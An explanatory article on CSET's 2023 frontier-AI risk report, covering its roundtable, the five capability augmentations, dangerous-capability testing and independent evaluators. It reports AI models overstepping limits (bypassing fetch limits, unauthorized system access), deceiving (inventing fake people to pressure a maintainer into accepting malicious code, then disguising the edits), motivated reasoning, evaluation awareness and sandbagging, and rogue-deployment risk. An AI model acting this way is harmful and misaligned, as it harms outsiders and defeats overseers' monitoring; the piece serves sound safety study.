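# "Skating to Where the Puck Is Going": CSET's 2023 report on frontier AI risks

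## What is the report, and who produced it?

*Skating to Where the Puck is Going*, by Helen Toner, Jessica Ji and colleagues, is a 23-page policy report on the risks of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or slightly beyond the current cutting edge. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that works on technology and national security, published it in October 2023. The report summarizes one virtual roundtable of ten people, which CSET and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, hosted in July 2023. The participants ran no experiments or surveys, so the report's claims are informed opinion.

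"Skating to Where the Puck Is Going" is about what would follow the large language models (LLMs) of 2023. An LLM is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of a passage. After further training to follow instructions, it can hold a conversation, as ChatGPT does, and the same model can translate, edit prose, solve mathematics problems and write software. Most earlier AI systems did one job. Toner and colleagues wrote that the new systems were hard for policymakers because research was moving fast and people could adapt one general-purpose model to many different uses.

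The title refers to Canadian ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous advice to skate to where the puck is going to be, which CSET offers to policymakers in the report's executive summary. The line is popular in the field. Price and Riley (2024), in *Policymaking Needs to Get Ahead of Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to the US Department of Homeland Security and explained that following it requires knowing the puck's direction and speed, being able to plan a way to it, and having the skill to carry out the plan.

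Participants at the roundtable complained that most debates about the future of AI were "anchored in current technologies", chiefly chatbots, and gave little sense of what might lie between the present and that future. Nolan and Foley quote the report's passage on this in *Pathways & Ideas*, a chapter of a Google DeepMind overview. The participants broadly agreed that much more capable systems would arrive within a few years. They discussed five augmentations, which are additions to an existing AI system that extend what it can do, such as the ability to browse websites or run code.

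Toner and colleagues conceded that their concerns were speculative, since researchers had seen these capabilities only "in primitive forms". They also held that waiting for definitive proof would be irresponsible, given how severe the harm could be. Nolan and Foley reproduce this passage in *Opportunities & Risks*. The argument works even if the harm is unlikely, as long as it would be grave and proof would come too late to be useful. A sceptic can accept both points and still ask which of the many conceivable harms deserve attention first. Because the report summarises one discussion, its only basis for an answer is what worried the participants.

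Governments were unusually receptive at the time. In July 2023, the month of the roundtable, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, which Google's *AI Principles 2023 Progress Update* lists among the year's milestones. By late October, according to the newsletter in which CSET (2023) announced the report, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had held two of nine planned forums on AI legislation, and other senators were already impatient with the pace. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were preparing a "light touch" bill under which developers would test and certify the safety of their own systems, while Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wanted licences for sophisticated general-purpose models. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. Two days later, the United Kingdom opened the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where,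 according to the UK government, countries reached "an initial mutual understanding of frontier AI".

### The participants

PNNL's *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023), an article from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, gives the participants and their affiliations at the time:

- **CSET:** Helen Toner, Jessica Ji and John Bansemer.
- **Google DeepMind:** Lucy Lim, Matt Botvinick and Mikel Rodriguez.
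- **ARC Evals**, a nonprofit group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and now goes by the name METR: Chris Painter.
- **Pacific Northwest National Laboratory**, a research laboratory of the US Department of Energy: Court Corley, its chief scientist for AI.
- **Centre for Long-Term Resilience**, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks: Jess Whittlestone.
- **Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley:** Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who worked in Microsoft's security research and held posts at two Berkeley policy institutions.

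PNNL calls these people participants. The Open Access Publisher and Free Library, an online collection, lists the same ten as the report's authors, and CSET's newsletter gives the first four names, "Toner, Ji, Bansemer, Lim", followed by "et al." The two descriptions could both be right, in which case the people who held the discussion also put their names to the account of it, and no outside observer wrote it up. CSET's three staff members are listed first, and CSET names Toner as the report's contact, which suggests that the think tank did most of the drafting.

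Toner was then CSET's director of strategy and foundational research grants, and is now its executive director. In 2023 she also served, unpaid, on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. A separate CSET paper, *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, figured in the board's dispute with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Axios (2023) reported this at the time, and Toner later confirmed it in remarks covered by Fortune (2024).

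### The roundtable series

DeepMind had been holding conversations of this kind since late 2022, when it and the Aspen Institute, a US policy forum, brought together two groups of experts from companies, universities and advocacy organizations. Those meetings led to a report called *A Blueprint for Equitable AI*, and DeepMind then set up a larger programme for 2023. Google DeepMind's *The Changing Landscape of AI*, the overview by Eimear Nolan and Rachel Foley, describes nine roundtables, each held with an outside partner and followed by a written report, although one of the nine was a workshop with the Brookings Institution and another was an art exhibition. The British Science Association covered AI in science, Chatham House covered data governance, and the Royal Society of Arts covered lifelong learning. CSET covered the risks of the most advanced models, the subject closest to DeepMind's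 own work.

Nolan and Foley write in *Programme Background & Process* that the partners led the design of the events because they knew the subjects, and that DeepMind chose not to be strict about how the conversations ran or what the partners produced from them. DeepMind and the partners compiled the reading for participants together. In *What We Learned*, Nolan and Foley acknowledge that this reading influenced how people framed the discussion, and they add that groups often found it easier to agree about existing problems than about future ones. That difficulty is relevant to the CSET roundtable, whose purpose was to look ahead.

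### How much influence did the AI companies have?

Four of the ten participants worked for companies that develop AI, three at Google DeepMind and one, Shankar Siva Kumar, at Microsoft. Toner sat on OpenAI's board, so half of the participants had a formal tie to a developer. Companies that expect regulation have reason to try to influence the rules early. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them to suit themselves. Toner and Fist warned of capture by "powerful incumbent companies" in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a CSET post from the same month.

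Company influence is plainest in the choice of topics. The five augmentations came from material Botvinick presented, and Nolan and Foley, writing for DeepMind, say "we proposed" the list. So an AI company supplied the framework for the report's account of where risk would come from. This was reasonable, because the participants wanted to know what developers were about to build, and a senior researcher at a leading laboratory knew more about that than almost anyone outside. CSET's *Summary of “Skating to Where the Puck is Going”* argues that the concentration of expertise in the private sector hinders government oversight, but the roundtable itself had to rely on that expertise for its information.

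CSET formally answers the worry with a disclaimer. It states in the executive summary that the themes "do not necessarily reflect the organizational views of either Google DeepMind or CSET", and in the two-page summary it extends this to the recommendations. The disclaimer means that readers shouldn't treat the text as either organization's position. It protects DeepMind at least as much as the reader, and it isn't evidence about who influenced the text.

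The report's content makes it unlikely that it was written to keep regulators away. Several participants thought that the arrangements of 2023 might place too much of the responsibility for managing risk on industry, so CSET concludes that governments need enough technical skill to support independent audits and run their own tests. It also raises the possibility of requiring companies to test their models and report dangerous capabilities.

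Still, they are weaker evidence of independence than they look. "Several", in a group of ten, may be three or four people. Toner and Fist note that Google and Microsoft had each published policy agendas for frontier AI by then, so both companies already supported some regulation. A large developer can also bear the cost of reporting rules more easily than a small one. One option in the executive summary, lower liability for companies that disclose problems responsibly, would directly benefit developers. It may still be good policy, since a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to keep quiet about problems it finds.

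When CSET held workshops that summer with another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, it invited both sceptics and supporters of regulating frontier AI. The roundtable participants came disproportionately from AI companies, security research and groups that study extreme risks, and none came from a civil rights organization or a consumer group. Agreement within such a group that frontier models pose serious risks carries less weight than it would among people whose initial views differed more. The list of coming developments is best read as an informed view from inside the industry, while the demands on government and companies show fewer signs of company influence.

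### What counts as frontier AI

Toner and colleagues had no precise definition of "frontier models", but wrote that readers could take the term to mean models "comparable to or slightly beyond the current cutting edge". In July 2023, the month of the roundtable, Anderljung and colleagues had defined the term by danger in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), as a highly capable foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks) that could have abilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Whittlestone co-wrote that paper and also took part in the roundtable.

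The two definitions cover different models as time passes. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the cutting edge during the roundtable but has long since fallen behind, so it no longer counts if "frontier" means the cutting edge. If "frontier" means a level of risk, a model that was dangerous enough to count in 2023 still counts, and the category grows each year as smaller and cheaper models reach the same level. Toner and Fist point out that the risk-based definition would in time cover models far behind the state of the art, which is an odd use of "frontier", but they see its appeal because risk is the reason to regulate these models at all.

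Toner and Fist preferred to base regulation on the cutting edge because nobody knows what the next and largest models will be able to do, so that is where a government most needs to see what is happening. They also distinguished a "thin" frontier, which includes only models with unprecedented abilities or scale, from a "thicker" one that also includes systems a little way behind. Neither version deals well with specialized systems. A much more advanced successor to AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, might pose serious risks in biology without being general-purpose, and Toner and Fist left open how regulators should handle it.

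Some of the researchers who wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* later combined the two meanings in Lawfare, describing frontier models as both at the frontier in their capabilities and potentially dangerous. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published ahead of the Bletchley summit, used a moving standard, defining them as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Sexton (2026) still takes this approach in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, which defines them as the most advanced and capable models at a given time. Sexton accepts the amount of computation used in training as a workable stand-in for now, but wants definitions that follow capabilities as the field changes.

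## Which developments did it expect to make AI riskier, and what has happened since?

Toner and colleagues made very few predictions that events could prove wrong. The participants expected much more capable systems "within the next few years". One passage contains a stronger prediction, that frontier systems would soon be able to act on the open internet and on users' own data and applications. Most of the rest is a list of concerns without probabilities. According to the report, AI "may become capable of posing novel risks" in fields such as bioweapons and cybersecurity. CSET's two-page summary uses slightly stronger wording, calling the risks "likely significant".

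The five augmentations mostly described work already in progress. CSET's executive summary introduces them as ways in which developers were already extending their systems, and the list Botvinick brought to the roundtable matched the plans of his employer, Google DeepMind. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the company hoped that its next models would work across many modalities and handle complex tasks involving memory, planning and external tools, which covers four of the five. All five have since arrived, which was not hard to predict given the work underway. It is harder to tell whether they added risk in the way the participants feared.

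### The five augmentations

Multimodality is the ability to take in or produce several kinds of material, such as text, images, audio and video. An LLM handles text by splitting it into small pieces called tokens and converting those into numbers. A CSET explainer from early 2024 describes how developers did the same with pictures and sound, so that one model can process them all. Each new kind of input also gives attackers another way in, for example by hiding instructions in a picture. After the roundtable, PNNL raised concerns about this vulnerability and about the spread of misinformation. Multimodality also matters for risk because a model that can read a screen can operate software built for people. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini already accepted images by early 2024, and multimodality is now an ordinary feature of leading models.

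Tool use lets an AI system take actions. The model still only produces text, but software around it, which developers call scaffolding, carries out some of that text as commands and returns the results. Some participants thought this the most worrying augmentation in the near term. Nolan and Foley quote their reasons in *Opportunities & Risks*: "the wide array of potential actions it enables" and the chance that those actions would have serious and unpredictable results. When a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still has to act on it and may notice the mistake, but that check is gone if the model can submit the form or run the command itself.

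Tools that let AI systems act, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, have since become common. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined 177,436 tools that developers made between November 2024 and February 2026 for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Over that period, tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of use, while the rest only read or analysed data. Most of the tools that act did medium-stakes work, though some could make financial transactions. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, so the growth came mainly from programmers.

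Deeper reasoning and planning means breaking a goal into steps, carrying them out and adjusting when something goes wrong. Long plans are difficult because errors accumulate. If a model completes each step with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the plan, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. A 20-step plan succeeds about 36% of the time with 95% reliability per step, and about 82% of the time with 99%. A small improvement in reliability therefore makes much longer tasks possible, including harmful ones, and a model that can repair its own mistakes does better still.

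This was an obstacle in early 2024. CSET noted that one of Google's models could plan four steps for a robot picking up an object, but that LLMs could not reliably work out the clicks needed to buy the cheapest flight between two cities. CSET's later workshop report, *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, still called agents "somewhat rudimentary", though quickly improving. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

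Memory lets an agent work for far longer than its model's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, would otherwise allow. Zyte's *Why 10 million tokens won’t save your AI agent*, a blog post by a company that sells web-data tools, describes how this works in practice. Every few turns, the scaffolding removes bulky results from the agent's context and leaves a note of which file holds them. If the window still fills up, a second, cheaper model summarizes what has happened and what remains to be done, and the agent starts afresh from the summary. Memory also lets an agent that is doing harm continue for longer, and a mistake or planted instruction that gets into the saved notes can affect everything that follows.

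The sources describe the last augmentation differently. CSET's executive summary lists increased interaction "between AI systems", and its two-page summary lists interaction "with other systems", but *Opportunities & Risks* lists interaction between AI systems "and users". CSET's wording is the better guide because it comes from the report itself. It is also more informative, since millions of people were already talking to chatbots in 2023. When one AI system passes work to another, an error or a malicious instruction can spread before any person sees it. Agents now routinely hand tasks to other agents, as the second model in Zyte's example shows, but there is much less public evidence of harm from this than from tool use.

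### Tool use on real websites

Anthropic has published some of the most useful evidence on whether the participants were right to worry about tool use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), released on 9 October 2026, describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models during testing and internal work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also reached data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*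 (Southern, 2026), it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

These cases are good evidence that tool use is unpredictable, but weaker evidence that the stakes are high. The incidents Anthropic had disclosed earlier are more relevant to the stakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the open internet, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. A model that believed its instructions would have thought it was attacking a practice target. A capable model, working tools and a human mistake together caused the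 harm.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That suggests such events are rare, but four in 481 million is not the risk per use, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Anthropic was also searching its own records with its own model. Most of those records came from testing and training, so they provide little evidence about what Claude does for customers.

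### Why capability alone does not determine harm

Toner and colleagues argued that a model's capabilities alone do not determine how dangerous it is. Many risks, they wrote, would come from the way models interact with their surroundings and with society. They gave two examples, which *Opportunities & Risks* reproduces. A model might explain how to make a chemical weapon and still be harmless if the authorities strictly control the ingredients. Another model might seem unable to run a large spear-phishing campaign, in which many people receive deceptive messages tailored to each of them, because its context window is too short for the whole job. But with tools and memory, it could use outside software libraries and save its progress in files. Testing the model alone would therefore overstate the danger in the chemical case and understate it in the phishing case.

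The chemical example from Toner and colleagues relied on control of materials for safety, not on missing skill. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, from the American research organization RAND, disputes a related assumption about biology, that making a weapon takes hands-on skill which nobody can learn from text. It uses the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and finds that three AI models from 2024 could give accurate technical instructions. This does not refute the chemical example, but if models can supply much of the know-how, safety depends more on controlling materials, and the Norwegian evidently got the ones he needed.

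The phishing example has held up better, although the evidence is incomplete. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes operators who looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. They considered analysing web content, generating a list of email targets from it, and writing something likely to interest each one. OpenAI could not confirm that the operators went ahead, but they had at least thought of connecting a model to other software in the way the CSET report described.

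### Cyberattacks

Toner and colleagues listed several dangerous capabilities that companies had begun to test for. Experiments have since produced a good deal of evidence for one of them, offensive cyber operations.

The cyber results changed quickly during 2026. In April, AISI reported on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and getting through 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

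AISI then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest one so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers left no deliberate way in. It took five months to build, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. She gives these figures for three OpenAI models:

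| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. Runs of this length require knowledge of hacking as well as planning, memory and tools. Toner and colleagues listed the last three as separate augmentations, but they turn out to be most dangerous when combined.

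The test still differed from a real attack in ways that made it easier. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. Models are further from perfect scores on other tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular set the model problems on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy problems, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. Even so, the participants' concern about cyberattacks was well founded, because a model can now break into a hardened network without human help for less than the price of a day's skilled labour.

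### Should governments act before there is proof?

Toner and colleagues thought it irresponsible to wait for definitive proof. Their argument depends on how a precaution's cost compares with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and reduces the probability of some harm by *d*, and the harm would cost *H*. The precaution is worth taking when *d* × *H* is greater than *C*, so even a small *d* can justify it if *H* is large enough.

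The report argues that *H* could be very large but gives no estimate of *d*, and without one we can't calculate how much a government should be willing to spend. The argument is strong for cheap, easily reversed measures, such as asking companies to test their models and share the results, but much weaker for expensive ones. A rule based on a mistaken forecast may burden harmless products, miss the real danger and be hard to repeal. Toner and Fist had a similar worry, writing that none of the 2023 proposals for regulating frontier AI was "shovel-ready" and that some raised more questions than they answered.

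The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit to measures that turn out not to work, while those that wait for strong evidence may leave people exposed. StationLM's summary of a podcast with two of the report's lead writers, Stephen Clare and Stephen Casper, describes policymakers as forced to act on incomplete information. CSET has continued to favour preparation. According to its *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop it held in July 2025 concluded that automating AI research warranted preparation, even though experts disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were.

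Recent forecasts of AI's hacking ability have been too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. The revision raised the implied growth from a little under threefold a year to almost sixfold. When AISI published the Zero Energy results in December, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

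Governments also need to know how long they have between a capability appearing and it causing harm. In *Opportunities & Risks*, Nolan and Foley treat these as separate timelines and argue that policy responses will depend more on when the harm is expected. They make this point near their discussion of the CSET roundtable but do not attribute it to that event. Google DeepMind's overview draws on nine roundtables, so crediting the point to Toner and colleagues would require better evidence.

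The gap exists because it takes time to put a new capability to use. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* points out that people need time to fit AI into their work, and that real problems are messier than test questions. Criminals presumably face some of the same delays. The gap is probably shorter for cyberattacks than for weapons that require materials and a laboratory. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that cyber threats have materialized faster than others because models can work directly with code and networks, and because developers can easily check whether an attempt succeeded, which makes the skill easier to train.

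A policy that waits for harm also depends on someone noticing the harm promptly. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's system during a test. Anthropic's first search of its records missed the incident, and the company found the relevant transcripts only in August, while collecting material to share with METR.

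## What can testing for dangerous capabilities show, and who should do it?

Developers test their models partly to find a dangerous ability before it harms anyone. By the time of the roundtable they had begun to run model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. CSET lists six capabilities that these tests looked for:

- autonomous replication, the ability to acquire resources, make copies of itself and adapt to new challenges
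- knowledge of how to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations, meaning attacks on computer systems
- manipulating, persuading or deceiving the people who observe the model
- advanced cognition, such as long-term planning and correcting its own errors
- situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own development, testing and deployment

Situational awareness does no harm by itself, but it may let a model behave differently during testing. *Opportunities & Risks* reports that participants in the DeepMind roundtables strongly encouraged policymakers to watch for autonomous replication in particular. This is presumably because a system that can copy itself elsewhere would be hard to switch off.

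### How a test works

A test starts from a threat, such as criminals using a model to break into company networks. Testers build a task that resembles the threat, perhaps a simulated network with a protected piece of data inside, and give the model tools and time to find the data. Because a model may act differently on each attempt, they run the task many times and score how often the model succeeds or how far it gets. They then compare the score with a threshold and decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or test further.

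The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reports that internal teams at its member companies first assess what a model can do and then assess the measures meant to contain it. Outside organizations may check either assessment.

A high score is stronger evidence than a low one. A model that broke into the simulated network could probably break into similar ones, but a model that failed might succeed on another attempt. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 26% of the time therefore has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row. Testers need roughly 100 straight failures to rule out a success rate above 3% with 95% confidence. Even then, they are assuming that they gave the model suitable tools and instructions, and that it performed as well as it could.

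CSET calls evaluations "a productive first step" but warns against treating them as a comprehensive approach. It thinks that at best they give early warning of some risks, which could trigger mandatory reporting and additional safeguards. The absence of a warning doesn't show that a model is safe. *Opportunities & Risks* points out that testers usually design an evaluation for one particular risk, so they may miss a worrying ability that lies outside it. They also can't reproduce all the circumstances that affect whether a model causes harm.

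### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, one of UK AISI's tests of hacking ability also revealed deception. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs acted against real people and organizations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs.

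In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

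AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the agents internet access to measure the most they could do, so the agents had not escaped. It had given no instruction to leave outsiders alone because it assumed that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as intended, did not need one. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge, but AISI saw the same conduct in runs where the agent had what it needed.

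A score on a hacking test would not have revealed any of this. AISI found out because its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this incident and others at AI companies had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding.

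### Models that recognize a test

AISI calls testing what a model will do a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what it can do, because testers must find out whether the model would misbehave when it has the chance. Situational awareness makes both kinds of test less reliable. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that can tell a test from ordinary use and change their behavior in response, either by doing badly on purpose (sandbagging) or by acting more cooperative than they are.

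Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the July incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake. It often stated, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers keep such files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think a drive to finish the task probably caused it, but they lacked the details of Mythos 5's training that could confirm this.

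The model's answers to questions were a poor guide to its behaviour. In simulated replays of the incident, Mythos 5 often continued the attack in circumstances where it said, when questioned separately, that attacking would harm a real person. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays after the researchers added an explicit instruction to its working notes telling it not to. A developer that relied on questionnaires about the model's intentions would have judged it too favourably.

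AISI also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six did so in more than 8%. Of the newer Claude models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

That may be progress, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether its successors had become better behaved or better at noticing the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

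A test can understate the danger if the model suspects it is being judged and behaves better than it would elsewhere, or overstate it if the model thinks nothing around it is real and attacks more freely. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Ignoring such results would still be unwise, because in July Mythos 5 said its targets were simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

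Much of this evidence comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but say that they could not have understood the incident without that reasoning. Testers therefore need more access than just sending a model questions and reading its answers, and the developer has to agree to provide it.

### Who should run the tests?

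CSET proposed dividing the work among governments, developers and third-party evaluators, which are non-government organizations that test or audit models they did not develop. Governments should be able to specify and carry out evaluations. Developers should advance the science of evaluation and report their results, with encouragement and incentives from government. Third-party evaluators would add capacity, but CSET insisted that governments would still need to improve their own oversight.

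The report's first recommendation was therefore to spread AI expertise more evenly, especially within government, and to combine technical AI knowledge with knowledge of particular national security problems, so that tests would capture the most pressing risks. Neither kind of expert can design a good weapons test alone. A machine-learning engineer may know how to get the best performance out of a model, but not which step in making a pathogen most people fail at. A weapons scientist who knows that step may not know how to find out whether a model can help with it, and some of the scientist's knowledge may be secret. Governments are a natural place to combine both kinds of expertise because they employ many of the specialists and can handle classified information.

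AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the clearest example of what CSET had in mind. It builds and runs its own tests, and for its study of the July incident it had full access to the reasoning of every model it analysed. The United States set up a counterpart in the Commerce Department and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

All three parties had a role in the July investigation. AISI and Anthropic shared their findings and published separate analyses on the same day. A few researchers at each organization could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read redacted ones. AISI also gave METR access for an independent review. But the test that had gone wrong was run by AISI, a government body. AISI conceded that it had been too slow to revisit its judgment about open internet access as models improved, so public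 expertise needs outside checks as well.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Third-party evaluators have far more access than they had in 2023. For a risk report in the first half of 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). An evaluator that could test only released products would have struggled to study that risk.

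METR then placed staff inside Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six of them access much like an employee's and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Under the agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The comparison is a little generous, because Anthropic chose METR, while banks don't choose their examiners.

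In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows what outsiders lose when a report is redacted. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks on site, used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and drew on internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free.

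METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. In the public part of the evidence, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

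An outsider who has only those numbers could believe that AI R&D barely accelerated or that its pace nearly tripled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, which might have narrowed that range. The evaluators also write that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it, so they have to rely on METR's judgment.

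Anthropic said that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might speed it up everywhere. But a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors, and readers cannot tell the two motives apart.

The terms did protect METR's ability to disagree. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

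METR also had the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could check the public version's wording, which the public could not do without inside access. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they had plausibly crossed the company's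 early warning threshold.

### Access for other researchers

CSET's two-page summary recommends support for organizations that can test and audit models, but makes no recommendation about giving researchers in general access to them. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), published the same month as CSET's report, considers how developers could give outside researchers just enough access for their work without releasing the models.

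Researchers without a contract have had a harder time. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms of service, or suspend the accounts of researchers who report flaws. Access varies from company to company even for evaluators and regulators. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports on a meeting of about 40 specialists and describes access as fragmented, largely dependent on private companies and without a shared definition.

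Restricting the deepest access to models makes sense because the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, are worth stealing, and criminals could use a model without safeguards. But a small group of evaluators working within an agreed scope will tend to investigate risks that they and the developer already have in mind. Researchers outside that group choose their own questions, so they are more likely to find a danger that nobody designed a test for.

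## What did it ask governments and developers to do, and what has been adopted?

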